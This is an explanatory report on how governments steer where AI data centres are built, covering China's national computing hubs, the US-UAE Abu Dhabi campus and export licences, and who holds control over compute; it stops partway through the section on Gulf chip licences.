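# State-directed AI data centre siting and national control of AI

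## What does it mean for a state to direct where AI compute is built?

State-directed siting of AI data centres is the use of government power to decide, or at least influence, where companies build the large facilities that train and run artificial intelligence. China has designated eight regions as national computing hubs. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with the United States over chips for very large campuses in the Gulf, the European Union has a scheme for "AI gigafactories", and the US federal government offers private builders land and quicker approvals. All of them want more compute, the processing capacity AI models need, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

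Governments mostly direct siting by changing the terms on which companies can get electricity, land, money or chips. Few order a data centre built on a particular site. Official documents often call the goal sovereignty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, finds that language in both Indian and European policy. But even when a data centre is on a country's soil, a foreign company may run it, another state may license its chips, and the host government may not know what those chips are computing.

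### Inside an AI data centre

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the industry, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings are usually within 10 km of each other. The chips (AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100) sit in racks a little over two metres tall. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove heat at that density, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The data centre also contains ordinary processors, storage, network switches, batteries, backup generators and a substation, and the AI chips account for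 less than half of its electricity use.

These machines do two different jobs, training and inference. To train a model, a developer passes a very large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers have preferred to keep a training run on one site with very fast internal links. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it consists of many small jobs that an operator can spread over many places. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training (the training of the most capable general-purpose models) at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴.

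The same data centre can be used for training or inference, and most of the work is no longer training. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, wrote in 2026 that the energy balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference", in a passage quoted by the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. Even within research and development, Ostrovsky shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of the compute at the three developers with estimates. The rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. So a government that attracts a large data centre may not have attracted frontier training, and may have trouble finding out whether it has.

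### What limits the choice of place

Electricity matters most. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW) by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. A mid-sized country can host a few gigawatt-scale sites but would struggle to host an industry on the American scale.

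A country may also have enough power but be unable to deliver it to the site. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with lead times of up to six years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Companies that want to start sooner therefore generate their own power. Ostrovsky reports that Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site into service in 122 days.

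Land and cooling are easier to arrange. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, but the land costs little compared with what stands on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the total cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, utility works and land together. Cooling mostly uses power or water. It takes from about 7% of a data centre's electricity at efficient hyperscale sites (those of the few companies that run very large clouds worldwide) to over 30% at less efficient corporate ones, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. A hot, dry site needs more power or water for cooling, but heat alone does not rule it out.

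Network links constrain siting less than one might expect. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a long chatbot answer takes about ten seconds to generate. Epoch AI estimates that a user would hardly notice the delay even if the data centre were on the Moon. The IEA observes that data centres persistently cluster around cities and fibre routes. The two findings are compatible, because some services, such as driverless cars, need short delays, and much of the existing stock was built around older kinds of computing. Training, at least, can be done at a remote site with good fibre.

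A state that directs where data centres are built also needs chips to put in them. China has the grid for very large sites, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

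### The instruments of siting

Governments have eight main ways to act on these limits.

The most visible method is the designated zone: the state names regions where data centres should go and treats projects there better, or refuses them elsewhere. Permits apply to individual sites. An American data centre typically needs building, water and air-quality permits, the last because its backup generators burn diesel. A company can sometimes avoid one state's permitting by putting equipment in another. For Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, which approved them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have done this to get faster approval.

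State control of grid connections is harder for developers to avoid, though on-site turbines have weakened it. Under the Irish rules described in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), the system operator considers whether a proposed data centre is in a constrained part of the grid, whether it can bring generation or storage on site to match its own demand, and whether it can cut consumption on request. Together, these criteria push projects away from the crowded parts of the network without specifying locations. A government can also steer projects more gently by leasing out its own land, which can spare a builder years of assembling plots and lets the government write conditions into the lease.

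Three more instruments work through money. A subsidy may be a grant, a cheap loan or a tax abatement. In a guaranteed purchase, public bodies promise to buy some of the capacity, so lenders can count on that revenue. Procurement rules determine which data centres may serve the public sector, which shifts demand without any payment to the builder.

The last instrument is the chip export licence, a government's permission to ship advanced chips to a given destination and user. A state other than the host usually issues it. The issuing state can attach conditions about who runs the site and who may use it.

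Some of these tools are much stronger than others. A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, so a $1 billion subsidy covers less than 3% of the cost and probably changes the choice only between locations that were already closely matched. Refusing a licence, or a grid connection where on-site power is impractical, can stop a project outright.

### Five levers of control

The instruments above determine where a data centre is built. Control over what happens inside it afterwards depends on five levers, which different parties may hold.

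1. Territory. The host state can regulate, inspect and tax the site, cut off its power and, in the last resort, seize it.
2. Operator. The company that runs the machines day to day decides who gets access to them and can shut a customer out.
3. Chip supply. The state that licenses the chips can refuse new deliveries or attach conditions to them, though its hold on chips already installed is much weaker.
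4. Finance or custom. Whoever pays for the building or rents its capacity can set terms and can take the money elsewhere.
5. Knowledge of the workload. Whoever knows what the chips are computing, normally the developer and sometimes the operator, can tell a frontier training run from ordinary service, and can disclose it or keep quiet.

International law gives states more than one basis for using these levers. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its soil, while the nationality principle lets it regulate its own companies wherever they operate. A government can therefore use an operator based in its country as a "hook" to reach into a data centre abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American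 hyperscale operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Leading developers often do not hold their own compute. OpenAI, for example, rents its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Colossus 2 shows that different parties can hold the levers even within one country. The site is in Tennessee, SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Nvidia designed them. The users are SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI. According to SpaceX's securities filing, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Grok 5 is in training there, and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at this site and its older neighbour, under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The custom lever is therefore strong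 but precarious. Because every party is American, the US government can in principle reach all five levers. No single government can count on that in Johor, Malaysia, where the company DayOne has one of the five largest AI data centres by power on Epoch AI's list.

The fifth lever is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and its likely chips from sales data, but often does not know who uses the site because rental arrangements are frequently secret.

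### How much compute, and how much power

Whether a given site matters for frontier training is largely a question of size, and one formula covers it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Compute here is a count of arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs.

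A run of 10²⁷ operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would need roughly 320,000 H100 chips. This assumes that each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, so it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Each chip draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts a chip and about 450 megawatts (MW) in total.

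The peak speed used here is right for 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion operations a second with a shortcut called sparsity, and half that without. But most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI can tell, and the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, which lowers the total. The power figure is too low, and correcting it raises the total. Its factor of 1.08 reflects a very efficient operator's average, but a grid connection has to cover the whole site's peak load, and Epoch AI's peak overheads imply 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per H100. Newer chips bring the total down again.

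| Assumptions for 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, average overheads | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| H100s, 16-bit, peak load of the whole site | 320,000 | 550–650 MW |
| H100s, 8-bit, average overheads | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| Newer Nvidia chips as at Colossus 2, 8-bit, peak load of the whole site | 160,000 | 165–190 MW |

An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip needed to match one H100's performance. The 450 MW figure is a rough estimate, accurate to within a factor of three.

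The largest training run in Epoch AI's public data is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The example, at 10²⁷ operations, is twice as large as Grok 4's run. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so 10²⁷ is probably an ordinary size for a leading developer's training run at the end of 2026.

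Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, one of the biggest sites, had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, and by November its estimate was 1.5 million. Even at the August figure, the whole site could finish the example run in about two weeks at 8 bits. Horinger, with 7% of the capacity, would need something like five or six months on the same assumptions. That is slow but possible, because a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A state could therefore host a frontier run without having the world's largest data centre on its territory. A few hundred megawatts and the right chips would be enough if the developer accepted a longer run, and a developer could also link several smaller sites by fibre.

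The four programmes differ in who supplies each of these things.

| Programme | Who decides the site | Who pays | Who operates | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national computing hubs | Central government names the regions; local governments and companies choose the plots | Telecoms carriers, cloud companies, local governments | Chinese carriers and cloud companies | Huawei and other Chinese designs, alongside Nvidia |
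| Gulf campuses | Host governments, subject to US export licences | Largely state-backed Gulf investors, with US partners | Gulf companies and US cloud companies | US designs, mainly Nvidia |
| EU AI gigafactories | The EU and member states choose among consortia's bids | Private-led consortia, with public money and guaranteed public custom | The consortia | Mainly imported US designs |
| US federal policy | Companies, within state and local permits; federal agencies offer land and faster approval | Companies and their lenders | Hyperscalers and other private operators | US designs, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's |

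## How does China steer data centres towards its national computing hubs?

China's policy is called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most of the country's data and most of the companies that want it processed are in rich coastal cities, while the interior has spare land and electricity. In 2022, about 80% of China's compute was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a sceptical study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The government wanted companies to build data centres near the power and send computing work to them by fibre.

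The idea came from Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the southwest. In 2011 a leading official there proposed a development zone called Gui'an, and the province later sought data centres to fill it. It offered five-year tax exemptions, a 15% corporate tax rate and a deregulated local electricity market. Huawei, Tencent, Apple and the state telecoms companies came, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (2025).

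This became nationwide policy in May 2021 through a plan by four national agencies: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state's economic planner), the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Energy Administration. The plan created eight national computing hubs containing ten data centre clusters.

| Hub | Position | Data centre locations in it |
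|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Around the capital | Zhangjiakou, Langfang |
| Yangtze River Delta | East coast, around Shanghai | Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | South coast | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Inland, around two very large cities | Chengdu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Southwest | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | North | Horinger, Ulanqab |
| Gansu | Northwest | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Northwest | Zhongwei |

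The planners gave the last four hubs work that doesn't need a quick response, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup storage. AI became a priority later. In October 2023, six agencies used MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) to call for more AI computing centres in the western hubs and in places that already had a strong AI base. Training suits remote sites, but the inclusion of places with a strong AI base gave coastal cities a reason to keep building as well.

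### Targets, power and state companies

A region designated as a hub gets investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, and in return its data centres have to meet targets for utilisation, energy efficiency and clean power. New sites must get more than 80% of their annual electricity from renewable sources, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report on research by the consultancy BloombergNEF. Operators can comply by running a direct line from a wind or solar farm or by buying certificates, so the rule favours windy and sunny provinces but doesn't strictly require operators to build there.

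The state also refuses projects. Quotas on energy consumption limit growth in the Yangtze River Delta. In 2023, six agencies called for closer scrutiny of new proposals where companies were using less than half of the existing rack space. In 2025, after a wave of speculative building, the NDRC tightened its review of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small projects. It also wanted developers to show a signed buyer for the computing power and a minimum rate of use, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). BloombergNEF finds that large projects now need national approval before construction.

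Cheap power is the main incentive the hubs offer data centres. The newest way to supply it is the "green direct connection", a line that runs from a wind or solar farm to a data centre without passing through the main grid. In Zhongwei, the state company China Datang brought a 500 MW solar plant with such a connection into service in May 2026. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) gives its expected output as 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 110 MW. That is perhaps half of what one large campus needs, and wind power has to supply the electricity at night.

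Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that energy policy has become a separate motive for steering data centres. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where an unusually high share of wind and solar power goes unused because there is too little demand nearby. China's June 2026 energy plan treats compute as a load that can absorb this surplus. If Ma is right, Beijing has a reason to want data centres in Inner Mongolia even when AI companies are unenthusiastic about going there.

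Where private companies hesitate to build, the three state telecoms companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) can do so instead. The Jamestown Foundation thought in early 2025 that Gansu and Ningxia might struggle to attract much other investment. China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 GW of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Because the government owns these companies, it can control their sites through the operator as well as through its authority over the territory. It has no such control over Alibaba or ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so it has to rely on regulation and persuasion.

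### The national computing network

Beijing wants the hubs to work as a single system. Officials like to compare it to a power grid, though the network moves jobs and data rather than computing power. A customer specifies how much computing a job needs, how urgent it is, what it may cost and which kind of chip it requires. A scheduling platform looks for a suitable data centre and sends the job and its data there over fibre. A hospital scan would be processed nearby, while a training run could be delayed until there is spare capacity in the west.

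To do this, the platform needs data on which machines are free. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test system that displays live data on AI computing around the country. Deng Qing, a director there, told People's Daily that such monitoring provides data on the distribution of resources, workload and utilisation. The system covers all ten clusters and some sites outside the hubs. By spring 2026 it covered 1.37 million petaflops, or about 72% of China's AI computing capacity. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly one H100-equivalent.) In September MIIT announced that monitoring was now nationwide. It is not clear whether the system covered the other 28% by then.

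"Workload" here probably means how busy the machines are. Deng describes a scheduling tool and does not suggest that it can identify the model a customer is training. A long training run at full load would presumably stand out on the display, but so would a popular chatbot. The government therefore has good information about its capacity and how heavily it is used, but the developers may still be the only ones who know what the chips are computing.

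Dispatch is less advanced than monitoring. The national platform lists more than 2,000 computing products and connects to over 300 large models, according to People's Daily's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026), which makes it sound more like a marketplace than a system for centrally assigning computing jobs. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's own scheduling platform, said in June that it was still necessary to work out how to schedule resources, whether one authority should do it and how to share the proceeds.

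There are also technical obstacles. Reuters reported in 2025 that many remote western sites had missed a target of 20 milliseconds for network delay, though such delays hardly matter for training. The mix of chips is a bigger problem, because the centres use both Nvidia's and Huawei's, and developers generally have to adapt software written for one before it runs well on the other. An engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, told a conference that users would not need to worry about which chips they were using. According to the engineer's slides, China aimed to standardise connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

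### Has compute moved inland?

At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity, more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to official figures reported by CGTN (2026). But ChinaTalk starts from a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces and concludes that the westward move is mostly illusory. The ranking's top ten are, in order, Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong.

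Both can be true because eight of those ten places belong to a hub, but only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the remote interior that the slogan brings to mind. The others surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Langfang, in Hebei, has 36 data centres about an hour's drive from Beijing, and any AI capacity in them counts towards the 80%. The hub share is therefore good evidence that China has concentrated its AI computing in the designated regions, but very weak evidence that the computing has moved west.

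The ranking is somewhat old, though, and the north has grown quickly since. Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled its capacity in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That is about a sixth of the national total of 2.185 million petaflops at the end of June. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls when planners chose it in 2021, but had more than 110,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the provincial governor expected it to pass 150,000 that year, according to *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026). By June, People's Daily expected more than 200,000.

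Satellite evidence suggests the Inner Mongolian figure is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts one campus there at 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts another at 81,000. If the officials count chips roughly the same way, these two sites make up more than half of the region's capacity.

BloombergNEF finds that over half of China's data centre pipeline is in the north and northwest. It expects the region to overtake the established urban areas by 2028, but the region might still have only a third of the country's operating capacity in 2030. These shares are not directly comparable with the AI figures, because BloombergNEF measures electrical capacity at all data centres. The boom towns are also not especially far west. Ulanqab, for example, is about 350 km from Beijing, less than two hours by fast train. Compute seems to have moved out of the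 big cities, with the most successful "western" sites being the ones closest to Beijing.

### Cheap power and empty racks

The NDRC originally justified the policy on the grounds that electricity can be 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimates that for a 400 MW AI site it is only about 5% of the total cost over three years. Both figures can be right, because operating costs exclude the chips and the building, which make up most of the total. Zakaria's figure is more relevant to the choice of site. Halving the price of power would save about 2.5% of the total cost, and an operator could easily lose that through idle chips or slow repairs. Skilled staff are scarce in the west. In a 2021 survey cited by ChinaTalk, 87.5% of China's data centre workers were in the north, east and south.

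Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centre in Ulanqab, gives a much larger estimate of the benefit, saying the company saves 5 billion yuan ($742 million) a year on electricity compared with other cities, according to Yicai's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. This is hard to reconcile with the local statistics. Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that all the data centres in Ulanqab together used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. At that rate, even if Alibaba used all of the electricity, it would have to save more than 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which is roughly the full price of industrial power in eastern China. Wang may have been referring to the campus at its planned size.

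The availability of power is a better argument for building in the interior than its price. BloombergNEF notes that in some parts of China, connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building it. Leaving chips in a warehouse for a year for lack of electricity costs far more than a lower tariff saves.

Many of the early inland centres had power but too few customers. ChinaTalk retells a state newspaper's account of an AI computing centre sited more than 20 km outside a western city for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, those servers ran at under 30% utilisation, and the centre cost over 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to operate. Four sources told Reuters in 2025 that utilisation across China's data centres was similarly low, at around 20 to 30%. Reuters also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared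 with 11 in all of 2023.

Demand seems to have caught up since then, at least in the best locations. Zhang (2026) reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* that Ulanqab had 720,000 racks in October 2026, with 460,000 in operation. Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy of about 76% for the area around Horinger. However, these figures measure racks in use, and the chips in those racks can still be idle.

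### How much money, and whose chips?

In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected computing hubs. State companies would run most of the data centres, and at least 80% of the chips would be domestic. A day later, the research firm Trivium China replied in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that the figure dated from January 2025. Officials had given it when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure, as a projection of the total investment the programme would bring about, so it was not a new state budget. Trivium also thought the sum small, at about $60 billion a year, when American hyperscalers were due to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone.

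The government has since doubled the number. On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson said that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is about $118 billion a year, still less than a sixth of the American figure, so Trivium's point about scale still holds. Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) reported that in late August the NDRC was still designing the financing for computing and five other infrastructure networks, including water and power grids.

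In September MIIT set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by the end of 2030, about four and a half times the June 2026 level. The nationwide total in June was equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, compared with about 1.5 million for Colossus 2 alone.

Closing that gap takes chips as well as money, and Beijing has restricted which chips its data centres may use. In November 2025 Reuters reported an order requiring state-funded data centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. According to Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel planned purchases, while the authorities would decide on projects further along case by case. At least one project in a northwestern province, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, stopped before construction began.

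The order applies well beyond government-owned sites, because most Chinese data centres have had some state support. AI data centre projects have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021. The order also shifts control over the hubs' chip supply away from Washington, which can cut off the next delivery to a hub that depends on Nvidia but has much less power over one that runs on Huawei's chips. The 80% domestic share in Bloomberg's report is less strict than the order, presumably because the wider network would include privately funded centres and older machines.

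How much performance a site loses by using Chinese chips depends on which foreign chip it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei that draws about 169 MW and probably uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The site has the computing capacity of 32,000 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger gets two and a half times as much computing from almost the same power. Compared with Nvidia's newest chips, however, Huawei's Ascend chips are less efficient. On Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend sites need at least one and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing. The two policies therefore fit together to some extent, because a country with less efficient chips gains more from putting them where power is plentiful.

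Chip supply may be the harder problem. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, but projects in operation account for only 7.46% of that, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Trivium does not think the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips, so it would depend heavily on how fast Chinese manufacturers can expand.

### Provinces, companies and frontier models

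Beijing's difficulty with the provinces has mostly been holding them back. Local governments want hubs because they expect them to bring growth. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that Guizhou's economy has grown by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but that its wage growth was the second lowest in the country and its debts are among the heaviest. State money has also gone to computing centres outside the scheme. Xinjiang, which is not a hub, accounted for most of the 12.4 billion yuan in state procurement for computing centres that Reuters found for the first part of 2025.

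The central government tried to rein in local data centre building in 2023, in 2025 and apparently again this year, which suggests the earlier attempts did not fully work. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) describes rumours in July 2026 of new NDRC and MIIT guidance on which kinds of data centre local governments may build. BloombergNEF's finding about national approval for large projects came two months later, so the rumour may well be at least partly true. But the central government also keeps encouraging expansion. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May to promote the national network, and local officials could reasonably take that as permission to build.

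Private companies have more freedom over where to build. The NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play a "decisive role" in the network (Zhang 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). ByteDance is building in Ulanqab but also in Datong, in neighbouring Shanxi province, which is not part of any hub. Alibaba has a site in Ulanqab, but *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, by Blackridge Research, reports that it is also expanding in Hangzhou, Nantong and Heyuan, all in coastal provinces. DeepSeek and Z.AI, two leading model developers, are building sites of a gigawatt or more in the north. It is difficult to tell how much of this is due to policy, because a company that simply wanted a lot of power near Beijing would end up in much the same place as one following the hub plan.

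Beijing's siting policy has had the least influence over frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* cites a late-2025 Financial Times report that the two companies were increasingly training their most advanced models in leased data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use high-end Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was the exception, having stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American export bans and trained in China, according to International Business Times' *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. Smaller developers have tended to rent from Chinese clouds, including those of Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*.

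That account is now a year old, and training on Chinese chips has since advanced. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meituan trained it entirely on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Trivium China (2026). A month later the NDRC announced that the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 accelerators was in operation, as Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reported.

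The VNET campus in Ulanqab may be the best indication of where this is going. VNET, which built the campus, says it is oriented towards large language models and handles training-related work. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips there, but labels this speculative. At its present size, the campus could complete the 10²⁷-operation run from the earlier example in about four months, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, which may be generous for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, enough to do the same run in under six weeks. If the campus is ByteDance's, the company would then have much less need to train abroad for lack of capacity at home, though it might still do so to use Nvidia's better chips and software.

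## What have the Gulf states and the United States gained from their compute deals?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres but, unlike China, no AI chip industry. Their plans depend on American export licences, and the US government has used that dependence to obtain investment, sales for US companies and promises about China. By December 2026 the UAE had gained a privileged place in US export law and the first two buildings of a huge campus, while Saudi Arabia had gained less. The American gains are harder to count because several are commitments to invest or to limit ties with Chinese companies, which outsiders can't easily check.

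### What each side wanted

The UAE is trying to move its economy away from oil and wants to be an AI power in its own right. Hosting compute that foreign companies need would bring it influence as well as income. It could offer American developers capital and quick access to electricity, whereas in the United States they may wait years for a grid connection. But the Gulf's electricity is also limited. At full size, the planned Abu Dhabi campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

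Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips. The UAE also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Filling a country's data centres with Nvidia chips also makes a later switch to Huawei more expensive, because its engineers and software become suited to Nvidia.

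Washington also wanted money for data centres in the United States. The UAE promised "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. If matching means dollar for dollar, the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi commits the UAE to investing another $30 billion in the United States. American suppliers also earn money from the Gulf projects. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, according to Epoch AI's breakdown, so a $30 billion project should bring those suppliers about $20 billion.

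### The Abu Dhabi campus

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the data centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, under a new agreement between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42, an Emirati AI firm, is in charge of the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, Mohamed bin Zayed's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls the firm.

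The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster on Emirati land with American chips. G42 is building it, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

If G42 fills Stargate UAE's full gigawatt with Nvidia's newest chips, and those chips use as much power per unit of computing as the ones at Colossus 2, the site would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 40% of China's total in June 2026. The first 200 MW alone could complete the 10²⁷-operation training run used as an example earlier in under three months. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

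Construction began in 2025. In December 2026 Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers can use them. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates.

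That pace is respectable, but it isn't clearly faster than building in the United States. The first two buildings took about 19 months from unveiling to completion, while an entire gigawatt-scale site usually takes about two years. The Gulf's advantage may be clearer in later phases, when American builders are competing for scarce grid connections, but there is little evidence of it so far.

Officials have been revising the plan for the other 4 GW since Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the region in March 2026. Four of Reuters' sources expect a network of sites across the UAE instead of the single campus the two presidents announced. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

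### The first licences

Even after a presidential announcement, companies needed Commerce Department licences to ship chips. The department started with American operators in the UAE, such as Microsoft, which it licensed in the autumn of 2025. It was more cautious about Gulf companies, probably because they would own the hardware and G42 had a history of working with Chinese suppliers.

In November 2025 the department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns. Each could buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent, according to Stratfor's *U.S. Approves Sale of Advanced AI Chips to Saudi, Emirati Tech Companies* (2025). Particle News' *US clears Nvidia AI chip exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a digest of press reports, mentions security and reporting requirements.

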